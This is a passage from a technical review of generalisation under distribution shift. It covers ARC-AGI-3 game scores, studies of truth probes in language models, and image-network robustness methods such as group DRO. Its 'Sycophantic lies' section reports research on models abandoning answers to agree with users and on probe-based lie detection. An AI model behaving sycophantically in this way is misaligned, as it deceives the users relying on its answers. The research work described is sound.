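The results for o1-preview on rare tasks suggest that written reasoning can still work when a task is unfamiliar. A long chain of thought can break an unusual cipher into common steps, such as counting along the alphabet. Large models may be better at this because their training text contains these steps in many combinations, though o1-preview could also have practised similar puzzles during its reasoning training.

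### Games designed to be new

The ARC Prize Foundation built ARC-AGI-3 to test how well AI models cope with unfamiliar tasks. It consists of turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting. People can solve all of the games. When the Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best score by a leading AI model was 0.50%, according to figures it revised in April.

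By September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the Foundation's Standard harness, the software that passes information between the game and the model. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on the same harness. Astra's score rose to 99.9% on a second harness, which uses OpenAI's own methods for managing context. The results in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also show how scores varied with reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts:

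| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

On the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long conversations. Both columns use the same network, so the difference comes from how well the model can keep and use what it has worked out during the game.

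Low scores for earlier models may therefore have underestimated their ability to learn new games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level on the official harness, but Sol solved all six once it could retain its reasoning and compress its history. However, a change of harness cannot explain the rise from 7.8% to 62.7%, because both scores come from the Standard harness.

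Astra also learned quickly by human standards. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and recorded the median number of actions successful players needed for each level. On the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels.

### Better generalisation or wider training data

These gains could mean that models have become better at handling unfamiliar tasks, or that their training data now include more tasks of this kind. A similar question arose over CLIP, which had probably seen many drawings before researchers tested it on them. An invented example shows why the total score cannot settle it:

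| Model | Share of test tasks similar to training | Accuracy on similar tasks | Accuracy on other tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 20% | 90% | 10% | 26% |
| New, with wider training | 80% | 90% | 10% | 74% |
| New, with better generalisation | 20% | 90% | 70% | 74% |

The main ARC-AGI-3 scores come from the Semi-Private set, which is separate from the public games. Astra is therefore unlikely to have memorised the solutions, but it could have practised on games in the same style. ARC Prize does not discuss whether OpenAI trained it on such games. Astra's low number of actions could reflect either this kind of practice or an ability to learn unfamiliar games quickly, because knowing many similar games also reduces the need to explore.

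Both explanations may be partly true. Training on thousands of varied games could teach a model how to explore, form a guess about the rules and test it. A new game would then be in-distribution because it belongs to the same family, even if its rules were new. A model with this skill could be very useful, but its score would be weaker evidence of how well it handles problems that don't resemble a game with fixed rules. ARC Prize similarly notes that the benchmark is limited to deterministic games with closed-ended goals. It regards Astra's results as progress towards generalisation but does not claim that the model has general intelligence.

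The most direct test would repeat the cyclone experiment with games, by retraining a model on data without them and comparing the scores. That would be very expensive for a leading model, but researchers could try it with smaller ones whose training data are public.

A method that takes fewer resources is to compare old and new models on tasks that are equally similar to their training data, as Škrinjar and colleagues did with Boltz-1 and Boltz-2. For language models, this would require access to the training data and a good measure of similarity. Counting words would not be enough, because two games can look different but have the same underlying rules.

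Researchers could also change a familiar game so that its usual strategy fails, for example by swapping the effects of two controls or making a harmful object useful. A model that learns from what happens should adjust after a few moves, while one that relies on remembered rules should keep making the same mistakes. Testing human players on the same game would help show how confusing the change is. If the model failed, its moves alone would not show whether it had represented the new rule internally without acting on it.

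## Whether language models' internal record of truth survives a change of wording

When a language model gets a reworded question wrong, it may have no access to the fact in that wording, or it may encode the fact without using it. The answer alone can't distinguish these cases, so Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) examined models' activations in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*. They altered true and false statements in ways meant to preserve the content, such as adding typos, and measured how well a probe could still distinguish the true statements from the false ones.

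### Ten models and three ways of separating true from false

The ten models belong to the Llama 3, Gemma 3, OLMo and OLMo 2 families and have between 1 billion and 70 billion weights. The statements came from four datasets. True-False contains simple sentences about subjects such as cities and animals. MMLU, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA contain multiple-choice questions, which the researchers turned into statements by joining each question to one of its answers, right or wrong.

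Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Haller and colleagues scored each statement in three ways:

- A linear probe read the activations at the statement's last token.
- A non-linear probe, itself a small neural network, read the same activations.
- For the P(True) score, the model judged the statement itself. It saw six solved examples and then chose between A (correct) and B (incorrect). The score was $p_A/(p_A+p_B)$, where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the probabilities it gave to the two letters.

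The researchers altered the statements as follows:

| Alteration | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Typos | One to five random changes to characters |
| Punctuation | A stray symbol every 25, 20, 15, 10 or 5 characters |
| Negation | A "not" that makes true statements false and false ones true |
| Clause order | An unusual order, as in "In France, the city of Paris is" |
| Translation | Machine translation into French and Spanish |

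They trained new probes on each altered set and tested them on other statements with the same alteration. A low AUC therefore cannot be due merely to a probe having learned the style of the original statements.

To compare the alterations on one scale, they used each model's perplexity on the statements as a stand-in for distance from its training text:

$$\text{PPL}(u) = \exp\Big\{-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(u_i \mid u_{<i})\Big\}$$

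Here $N$ is the number of tokens and $P(u_i|u_{<i})$ is the probability the model gives token $u_i$ after the tokens before it. If three tokens have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is $(2 \times 4 \times 8)^{1/3} = 4$. If a typo lowers the last probability to 1/1,000, the perplexity rises to 20. In a text of 100 tokens, the same typo would raise the perplexity only from 4 to about 4.2.

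The developers of OLMo published its training text, so Haller and colleagues could check the perplexity measure by counting how often each six-token sequence in the statements occurs there. Across 12 versions of the True-False dataset, perplexity and the logarithm of the average count had a correlation of −0.69. This supports the measure, but with only 12 points the true correlation could plausibly be between about −0.2 and −0.9. OLMo's AUC also fell as the average count decreased.

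### How AUC changed with perplexity

All three methods had an AUC of at least 0.96 for Llama 3.1 8B on the original True-False statements. The non-linear probe's AUC for the same model ranged from 0.75 to 0.98 across the four original datasets.

For each model and dataset, the researchers fitted a straight line to the AUC and average perplexity of the different versions. A negative slope means that true and false statements became harder to separate as the text became less predictable. These are the slopes for the non-linear probe:

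| Model | True-False | TruthfulQA | OpenBookQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.07 | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.17 | −0.44 | −0.17 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.71 | −0.78 | −0.44 | −0.47 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.45 | −0.75 | −0.73 | −1.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.77 | −1.76 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −2.22 | −1.77 | −5.30 |
| OLMo 7B Base | −1.45 | −0.45 | −0.47 | −0.40 |
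| OLMo 7B Instruct | −1.37 | −0.38 | −0.50 | −0.49 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.68 | −0.54 | −0.66 | −1.66 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −0.62 | −0.63 | −0.50 | −1.20 |

Nearly all the slopes are negative. Llama 70B, the largest model, has the steepest slope on every dataset, while all four slopes for Gemma 4B are within one standard error of zero. Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' ability to separate true from false depends on how closely a statement resembles their training text, and that greater size may make this ability less robust.

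For MMLU questions that Llama 8B had answered correctly in their original form, the AUC was higher than for the full set but fell about as steeply (slopes of −0.67 and −0.53). A correct answer on a benchmark is therefore no sign that the underlying representation is robust. The researchers did not test whether the model still answered the altered questions correctly, so the comparison doesn't link the fall in AUC to wrong answers.

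### What the slopes measure

Haller and colleagues describe the slopes as standardised, but several slopes in the table are below −1. In a regression with one predictor, a standardised slope equals the correlation between the two variables, so it cannot be below −1. The slopes must therefore be on another scale, which Haller and colleagues do not specify. It is most likely percentage points of AUC per unit of perplexity. If so, a rise of 10 in perplexity on True-False would lower AUC by 4.3 points for Llama 8B, 15.3 points for Llama 70B and 0.7 points for Gemma 4B.

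The correlation can be recovered without knowing the scale, because dividing a slope by its standard error gives a number $t$ that has no units. With 12 points,

$$r = \frac{t}{\sqrt{t^2 + 10}}$$

On True-False, AUC falls as perplexity rises, and the two are closely related in both Llama models. The slope is −0.43 ± 0.07 for Llama 8B and −1.53 ± 0.34 for Llama 70B, which correspond to correlations of about −0.9 and −0.8. For Gemma 4B, the slope is −0.07 ± 0.07 and the correlation is only about −0.3.

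The size of a slope is a poor basis for comparing models, since each model's own perplexity supplies the scale. An invented example shows the problem:

| Model | Perplexity, original to altered | AUC, original to altered | Slope in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 to 20 | 0.95 to 0.75 | −2.0 |
| Y | 10 to 50 | 0.95 to 0.75 | −0.5 |

Both models lose 20 points of AUC, but X's slope is four times as steep because the alterations raise its perplexity less. A larger model usually predicts text better, including text with errors, so its perplexity probably covers a narrower range. If Llama 70B's slope of −5.30 is in points of AUC per unit of perplexity, its AUC would fall from a perfect score to chance with a perplexity increase of less than ten.

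A flat slope can also come from a probe that performed poorly even on the original wording. Haller and colleagues left Llama 1B out of their comparison of model sizes because its AUC was only 0.59 on the originals, which left little room to fall. The same problem may affect Gemma 4B, whose linear probe has a slope of 0.00 with a standard error of 0.00 on all four datasets. A probe with an AUC near 0.5 on every version would produce that result, as would a very wide range of perplexity.

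Text length also makes the slopes harder to interpret. The MMLU slope of −1.76 for Llama 8B comes from 11 topics, including high-school European, US and world history. These three have some of the steepest slopes, between −1.80 and −2.04, and their questions are on average about ten times as long as those in sociology. As the typo example showed, a few errors barely change the perplexity of a long text, so even a modest loss of AUC gives a steep slope. This may also explain why topics with more predictable text were not more robust, which surprised the researchers.

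### The choice of layer

The researchers tested probes on six layers of each model (four for Llama 1B), kept the layer that worked best on the original statements and used it for all the altered versions. If a model needs more layers to process a misspelt word, the truth of the statement might be easier to read at a later layer than the one they chose. Choosing the best of several layers on the original statements also slightly inflates the AUC used as the baseline for the decline.

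For Llama 8B, which has 32 layers, the six candidates cover the second half of the network. For Llama 70B, which has 80, the researchers tested nothing between layer 28 and the eighth layer from the end, a gap of more than half the network. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) got their best results from layer 33 of a later 70B Llama model.

P(True), which does not depend on a choice of layer, declines less for Llama 70B than for Llama 8B. The slopes are −0.37 and −0.64 on True-False, and −0.92 and −1.95 on MMLU. The evidence that the largest model is the least robust therefore comes mainly from the probes, where an unsuitable layer could account for some of the decline.

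### Typos, translation and negation

A fall in AUC shows brittle knowledge only if the altered statement still has a clear meaning. A typo can make a statement unintelligible or even turn a true statement into a false one, as when changing one letter turns "Tehran is the capital of Iran" into "Tehran is the capital of Iraq". Haller and colleagues do not report testing whether people could still judge the altered statements.

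Suppose a probe has an AUC of 0.98 on readable statements, and 20% of the statements become unreadable. If the probe scores the unreadable ones like a random mixture of true and false statements, the overall AUC falls to $0.8 \times 0.98 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.88$, even though the model's knowledge hasn't changed. But stray punctuation also reduced AUC, and it leaves the letters intact, so lost meaning is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

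Translation lowered AUC without measurably raising perplexity. Perplexity is an average over tokens, and when the model splits a French word into several pieces, some may be easy to predict, which would hold the average down. But the translated sentences may also be ordinary French or Spanish. In that case, distance from the training text doesn't explain the drop in AUC, and a more likely cause is that the models learned many of these facts mainly in English. The result supports the claim that wording matters but weakens the claim that perplexity captures its effect.

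Negation changed neither perplexity nor the probes' AUC. Haller and colleagues take this as a sign that the representations are robust to negation, but a simpler possibility is that the model's activations ignore the word "not" completely. "Paris is not in France" would then produce the same activations as "Paris is in France", and a new probe trained only on negated statements could still reach a high AUC by learning the reversed labels. P(True) did fall on negated statements, as one would expect if the model encoded the fact but sometimes failed to apply the "not".

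### Fixed and refitted probes

Earlier research on truth probes mostly tested whether a probe trained on one set of statements works on another. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) showed that a small network could use a model's activations to tell true statements from false ones, and Marks and Tegmark (2023) argued that a single linear direction separates the two across topics. Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) found that Azaria and Mitchell's probe failed on negated versions of its own training statements. According to Ying and colleagues, Liu and co-workers (2024) found that accuracy fell by about 25% when probes trained on a single dataset were tested on new ones, but that probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred well.

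Results with reworded text are just as divided. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) used models fine-tuned on wrong answers. A direction that separated the classes almost perfectly on the original questions had an AUC of only 0.52 to 0.59 on paraphrases. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes trained on original answers had an AUC of 0.926 on reworded answers to new questions. The second test changed the wording much less, only adding stock phrases such as "To be precise" before the answer.

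A fixed probe can fail because the information has disappeared or because the model encodes it differently. Haller and colleagues refitted their probes to avoid this ambiguity, but refitting has its own risk. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, found that probes refitted for each prompt could give widely different results where a single fixed probe gave similar ones.

Even a refitted probe can miss information outside the activations it reads. According to *LLMs Know More than They Show*, information about truthfulness is concentrated in particular tokens, but Haller and colleagues read only the last token of the input. A typo or a change in clause order could change which tokens carry that information.

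Such probes may not detect truth at all. Cheang, Chan and colleagues argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don’t Know?* that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, and that recall can look similar for correct answers and for errors based on learned associations. If so, a misspelt name might lower a probe's AUC by disrupting recall. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* argues that many studies rely on unrealistic synthetic statements, and proposes more plausible ones drawn from tables and from the models' own answers.

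### Depth and reasoning steps

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained linear probes at every layer of four models from the Llama and Gemma families. They kept the wording clean and varied what a model must do to check a statement:

| Task | Example |
|---|---|
| One fact | The city of Paris is in France. |
| Negated fact | The city of Paris is not in Australia. |
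| Two facts | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. |
| Counting two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille. |
| Counting five cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. |
| Arithmetic | 37 + 15 = 52, with up to three operations |

In Llama 8B, probes trained on single facts separated true from false almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. But between layers 4 and 10, the same probes had an AUC close to 0 on negated facts, so they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. This would happen if those layers encoded whether the city and country in a statement belong together but did not yet reflect the "not". In the middle layers, the probes worked on both single and negated facts.

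Bürger and co-workers (2024) had explained such failures with two directions, a general one that separates true from false in all statements and one that reverses when the statement contains a negation. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation each direction explains. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38% and the general one about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and co-workers had studied, each explained about 33%, and by layer 16 the general direction explained more than the reversing one. The two directions therefore explain equal shares at only one stage of the model's processing.

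For arithmetic and for counting more than two cities, probes could detect truth only in later layers, and less accurately. Probes trained and tested on lists of two cities had an AUC of about 1.0. Probes trained and tested on lists of five had about 0.8, and most of the drop came between two and three cities. With only two cities, the model can check both without counting. Probes trained on lists of two scored 0.57 on lists of five.

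The cities and countries are the same in all these tasks, so missing facts cannot explain the decline. Poulis and colleagues did not test how often the models could answer the counting questions, so their results do not show whether the probes missed a correct count or the models never computed one for the probes to find. The statements also become longer as the tasks become harder, which may contribute to the decline.

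The prompt also affects the truth direction. When the researchers put "Is the following correct?" before a statement and "Answer:" after it, the truth direction for single facts became almost perpendicular to the one without a prompt. When they removed "Answer:", the two directions were closely aligned again, so the question alone did not cause the change. A probe developed on bare statements may therefore work poorly on a model in conversation, where similar text surrounds every statement.

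### Sycophantic lies

Ying and colleagues tested whether probes transfer between different kinds of truth. They wrote or adapted true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four.

Probes trained on the five kinds of truth did not work on sycophantic lies, where a model changes its answer to agree with the user. To collect these lies, the researchers asked the model a science question, then asked it again, adding that the user had, for example, a PhD in the subject and favoured a particular option. If the model switched to that option, they counted the new answer as a lie. They paired it with a case in which the model kept its original answer to the same question despite a different suggestion. The probes had an AUC of about 0.55 on these pairs.

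In this test, an answer counts as a lie if the model has abandoned its earlier answer. The earlier answer may have been wrong, so the "lie" could be correct. A probe that measured factual truth perfectly could therefore do badly on this test, which makes the failure stronger evidence against a general lie detector than against a general record of facts.

When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the domains together, it did about as well in each domain as the best probe trained for that domain. They conclude that general truth directions exist alongside specialised ones, and that training on a single domain fails to find the general ones. But a probe trained on several domains could also succeed by combining features that each work in only one. Suppose one activation $a$ is +1 for true facts, −1 for false ones and 0 in the sycophancy data, while another activation $s$ does the same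 for the sycophancy data and is 0 for facts. A probe trained only on facts uses $a$ and is at chance on sycophancy. A probe trained on both can use the sum $a + s$, which separates both datasets perfectly even though they share no feature, and which could fail on a third kind of lie.

Ying and colleagues consider a similar explanation themselves, because the general direction did not seem to drive the model's answers. In Llama 8B, they added different truth directions to the activations and measured how strongly the model favoured correct answers over incorrect ones. Adding most of the specialised directions slightly strengthened this tendency, while adding the general one slightly weakened it. They advise training lie detectors on data as varied as possible, but not assuming that the detectors will work on new kinds of deception.

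They also offer a way to predict transfer. In earlier work, the directions for different tasks were often nearly perpendicular, which suggested separate kinds of truth. Ying and colleagues weight the comparison between two directions $w_A$ and $w_B$ by $\Sigma$, the covariance of the test activations:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

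This measure, the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, accounts for 98% of the variation in AUC between pairs of domains, compared with 56% for the ordinary angle. The close fit is not very surprising, because if probe B works well on the test data, a probe whose scores agree with B's must work well too. The result shows that the ordinary angle can mislead in a space of 8,192 dimensions where the data vary along fewer than 100. This is also a reason for caution about the perpendicular directions that Poulis and colleagues found under different prompts.

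Part of the separation between sycophancy and other kinds of truth arises after the initial training on web text. A probe trained on four of the five kinds of truth had an AUC of 0.74 on sycophancy in the base version of Llama 70B, but 0.62 in the chat version, which was trained further as an assistant. Training can therefore change how well a probe transfers even when the facts stay the same.

### Comparison with the work on images

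Most benchmarks for image networks compare one original test set with a few shifted ones. Perplexity gives a graded measure of distance, so researchers can see whether the separation between true and false statements declines gradually or breaks down at some point. Perplexity comes directly from the model under test, unlike the graded measure Kang and colleagues used for images, but this makes it hard to compare models.

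The probes also test knowledge that the model has to supply from its weights. A photo of a cow on a beach shows the animal's shape, so the network only has to extract it, but nothing in the sentence "The city of Paris is in France" shows that it is true. A typo can therefore cause errors both when the model identifies what the sentence is about and when it retrieves the fact. Researchers can use P(True) and the probes to study this knowledge separately from skills such as arithmetic or following instructions.

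Altered wording made true and false statements harder to separate for most of the language models, even though their training text was far more varied than the pictures used to train any image network in the earlier comparisons, and presumably included many typos and much French. A common hope for image networks is that broader training data will make unfamiliar cases familiar. In language models, broad pretraining evidently does not remove the problem, though the unclear slopes make it hard to tell how much it helps. None of these studies tested a model that reasons in writing before it answers, and such a model could correct the spelling or translate the sentence first.

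These results are compatible with those of Shi and colleagues, who retrained the heads of image networks on shifted data and often recovered much of the lost accuracy. Haller and colleagues also trained on shifted data and still found a decline, but the two studies emphasise different parts of the loss. Suppose a probe has an AUC of 0.96 on the original statements and 0.65 on statements with typos, and a refitted probe reaches 0.85 on the statements with typos. Shi and colleagues would attribute 0.20 of the loss to linear head bias, which refitting corrects, and 0.11 to shift sensitivity, which remains. Haller and colleagues would report only the drop from 0.96 to 0.85, so there could also be a large recoverable loss that they did not measure.

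How much a new head can recover also depends on the kind of shift. Shi and colleagues recovered the most when a planted digit or colour stopped predicting the label but the car or plane stayed as clear as before. That shift should not have degraded the representation of the vehicle, so a new head could use it. Typos and translation change the part of the input that carries the content. The most similar image test used later satellite photos, and there a new head recovered only a small part of the supervised network's lost performance.

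## Trials of methods meant to improve robustness

Researchers who propose a training method usually report that it beats ordinary training under distribution shift. These results depend on how carefully they tuned each method and which data they used to choose the settings, so comparisons that treat all methods alike are more informative.

### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, trained 45,900 networks to compare ordinary training with eight specialised methods, including IRM, DANN and a version of group DRO. Their testbed, DomainBed, contains seven image datasets. Each has several domains, such as photos and sketches of the same kinds of object, or wildlife pictures from different camera locations. The researchers withheld one domain at a time for testing and trained on the others. They tried 20 random settings for each method and repeated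 the whole study three times with new random choices. They concluded that carefully implemented ordinary training did as well as the best specialised methods on all the datasets.

It also beat the best earlier results they found on four datasets:

| Dataset | Best earlier result | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | 97.2% | 98.0% |
| PACS | 84.5% | 85.7% |
| VLCS | 75.9% | 77.4% |
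| Office-Home | 65.5% | 67.5% |

These margins are weaker evidence than the comparison within DomainBed. Most earlier work on PACS and VLCS used an 18-layer network, while Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a 50-layer one. They also altered the training images with random crops, colour changes and greyscale conversion, which imitates some differences between domains. All nine methods compared within DomainBed had these advantages.

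The specialised methods require a domain label for each training example but get no information about the test domain, so DomainBed tests them on unfamiliar shifts. However, most of its datasets show accuracy on the line, so networks that use spurious features may not score worse on them.

### Why the validation data matter

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three sources of validation data for choosing a method's settings: held-back examples from the training domains, each training domain left out in turn, and examples from the test domain. The last option uses information that a developer would not normally have.

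Colored MNIST, where colour is the better guide in training and the digit is the better guide in the test, shows how much the source can matter. Suppose one setting produces a network that follows colour and another produces one that reads the digit perfectly:

| Validation data | Colour network | Digit network | Network chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held back from both training environments | 85% | 75% | Colour |
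| Each training environment left out in turn | 85% | 75% | Colour |
| Test environment | 10% | 75% | Digit |

A method could produce the digit network and still lose the comparison, because neither legitimate way of choosing settings would select that network. If researchers use test data to tune their own method but only training data to tune ordinary training, the new method will look better even if it makes no difference. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore argue that a method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its settings.

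*Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) suggests that many existing methods may score low on DomainBed partly because spurious correlations in the validation data lead to poor choices of settings. If so, the scores show what a developer can expect in practice, but the same methods might produce more robust networks with better settings.

### Later comparisons

Jiang and Teney (2024), in *OOD-Chameleon*, cite six later studies to support the finding that no single method beats ordinary training across a range of datasets. They argue that each method suits particular shifts, and they trained a model to predict which of five methods will work best on a given dataset. The five are ordinary training, group DRO, duplicating minority examples, discarding majority examples, and a method that requires larger margins for minority examples. The model's inputs are the dataset's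 size and number of input dimensions, along with measures of how unbalanced the labels and attributes are and how easily a network can extract the spurious feature.

Jiang and Teney trained a selector to choose a method for each dataset. They report that its choices gave a lower worst-group error than always using any one method, including on datasets it had not trained on. But the selector mainly relies on labels for the spurious attribute, and they expect it to work only for shifts related to those in its training data. So choosing a method well still requires knowing roughly what will change.

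### Group DRO

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues developed for shifts in the proportions of known groups, minimises the average loss on the group where it is highest:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta;x,y)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $P_g$ for the distribution of group $g$ and $\ell$ for the loss on one example. In practice, training gives each group a weight $q_g$ and raises it when that group's loss $\ell_g$ is high:

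$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\,e^{\eta \ell_g}}{\sum_{k} q_k\,e^{\eta \ell_k}}$$

The constant $\eta$ controls how fast the group weights change. The table shows one update for the cow and camel photos with $\eta = 0.5$ and invented losses:

| Group | Share of photos | Weight before | Loss | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 47.5% | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Camels on sand | 47.5% | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
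| Cows on sand | 2.5% | 0.25 | 2.0 | 0.39 |
| Camels on grass | 2.5% | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.31 |

The network then takes a gradient step on the weighted sum of the four losses. Cows on sand now account for 39% of the weight, compared with 2.5% in ordinary training, and their share keeps growing as long as their loss is the highest.

Group DRO stops working once a large network has memorised the training set. Every group's loss, including the highest, is then close to zero, but the network can still misclassify new minority examples. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined group DRO with strong regularisation, such as a large penalty on the network's weights. On Waterbirds, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 76.9% with a standard penalty and 84.6% with a strong one, compared with 60.0% for ordinary training. On the celebrity photos, it reached 41.1% with a standard penalty, the same as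 ordinary training, and 86.7% with a strong one. The strong penalty alone does not explain the gain, since it lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds when used with ordinary training.

They also tried adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group and $C$ is a constant. With $C = 2$, this adds 0.27 for the smallest Waterbirds group and 0.03 for the largest. The added term raises the weight of small groups, on which networks usually generalise worse, without changing the gradient of any group's loss.

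Group DRO needs a group label for every training and validation example, so developers must know the spurious feature in advance. It also treats each group's training examples as representative of that group. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, point out that this is doubtful for a group with few examples. They re-split standard datasets so that the minority group itself differed between training and testing, and report that existing robust methods failed on these splits.

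Their own method also accounts for changes within each group by allowing the representations of the group's examples to move up to $\epsilon/\sqrt{n_g}$, where $n_g$ is the number of examples in the group. This distance is about eight times as large for the smallest Waterbirds group as for the largest. Developers still have to know the groups and choose $\epsilon$. The method also keeps each example's label fixed, so it does not account for concept shift.

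An unlabelled group can do worse under group DRO than under ordinary training. Suppose there are three equally common groups, but developers have labels only for A and B, and training must choose between two rules:

| | Error on A | Error on B | Error on C | Average error | Worst labelled group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 5% | 30% | 10% | 15% | 30% |
| Rule 2 | 15% | 20% | 40% | 25% | 20% |

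Ordinary training selects rule 1, while group DRO selects rule 2, which quadruples the error on C. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) proved a more general result in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*. Any set of groups contains at least one group whose omission either leaves ordinary training's solution optimal for group DRO or allows group DRO to choose a solution that is worse for the omitted group. This does not imply that every omitted group suffers.

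Methods that don't use group labels are not a safe substitute for those that do. On a registry of heart patients, Gourabathina and colleagues found that, without group information, worst-group accuracy was 93.3% for ordinary training and 89.9% for IRM. Two methods that give extra weight to difficult examples also did substantially worse than ordinary training on this data. The researchers' own method finds the directions in the representation where the network's errors concentrate and corrects its output only along those directions. It improved worst-group accuracy over ordinary training by 0.9 percentage points on the heart data and 6.1 points on intensive-care records. Because the method's developers ran this comparison, independent tests would be stronger evidence.

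### Corrections with eight minority examples

Delzer and Bender tested five correction methods under much harsher conditions than those in Waterbirds. They used nine datasets from five image collections, four of which came in two versions. Except for one collection of ovarian follicles, each dataset had 800 training pictures, with eight in each minority group, and two pictures per minority group for validation. The spurious features included background brightness, watermark boldness and the hospital that supplied a tissue sample.

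They first trained a ResNet-18 normally on each dataset and then tried to correct it. The table averages their test results over the nine datasets. Methods that need group labels had correct ones. Average group accuracy gives every group equal weight.

| Correction | What it changes | Average group | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | Fits the head to equal numbers from each group | 68.8% | 35.8% |
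| Group DRO | Retrains the network with more weight on the worst group | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC | Removes the direction in the activations that encodes the spurious feature | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | Penalises the output's sensitivity to that direction | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| CFKD | Adds altered pictures labelled by a teacher | 84.1% | 63.4% |

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) uses an image generator to alter a picture just enough to change the network's prediction. For example, the generator may make a watermark bolder until the network predicts "smiling" for a person who isn't smiling. A teacher then labels the altered picture "not smiling", and CFKD adds it to the training data as a new minority example.

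CFKD had the highest average group accuracy on six of the nine datasets, but it also received a teacher's judgments, which the other methods did not. In practice the teacher would be a human expert, but Delzer and Bender used a network they had trained on data without the spurious correlation. It judged four altered versions of every training and validation picture, or 4,000 for a dataset of 1,000. The results show that a reliable teacher can make up for a lack of minority examples, but not that CFKD uses the same information more efficiently than the other methods. Delzer and Bender have both co-written papers on CFKD.

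The test also put last-layer retraining and group DRO at a disadvantage. Both started from networks that had usually memorised the minority examples, so there was little error left to correct. Last-layer retraining had to reuse 32 training images, although it works better with new ones. On the follicle images, where the smallest group had 93 training examples, it reached an average group accuracy of 82.7%, close to CFKD's 83.9%. It was the best method on one version of the tissue dataset, where CFKD brought no improvement.

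With two validation pictures per minority group, a network that classifies half of the group correctly has a one-in-four chance of getting both right. If a developer tries 20 settings that each produce such a network, about five will appear perfect on that group. This mattered most for P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, which have many settings. On the follicle data, choosing a different kind of direction for P-ClArC would have raised its average group accuracy from 76.6% to 81.1%, but the worse version scored higher on the validation data.

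Delzer and Bender also tried to find the groups automatically by clustering heatmaps of the pixels or internal features that had influenced each answer. After much manual work, they obtained usable labels for five of the nine datasets, but the labels were consistently accurate only for simple synthetic squares. In the celebrity photos, the clusters often followed background colour instead of gender, the spurious feature under study. CFKD was the only method that needed no group labels, although its teacher has to recognise the core feature. Each test covered only the spurious feature planted or already known in that dataset, so none of the five methods was tested on a different kind of shift.

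### Fine-tuning without losing useful features

Developers often fine-tune a pretrained network, which means adding a new head and training the whole network on their own data. This can damage features that would have been useful after a shift.

Suppose a pretrained network computes the feature $b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$, with $b_1 = b_2 = 1$. The input $x_1$ carries information about an animal in daytime photos, and $x_2$ carries the same information in infrared photos. A new head multiplies the feature by $v$, which starts at 0. The correct output is 2 whenever either input is 1. All the training photos are taken in daytime, with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$.

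Gradient descent on the squared error changes $v$ and $b_1$ together until $v b_1 = 2$. With very small steps, $v^2 - b_1^2$ stays at its starting value of −1, so training ends at $v \approx 1.25$ and $b_1 \approx 1.60$. But $b_2$ is still 1, because $x_2$ was always zero.

| | Head $v$ | $b_1$ | $b_2$ | Daytime output | Infrared output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
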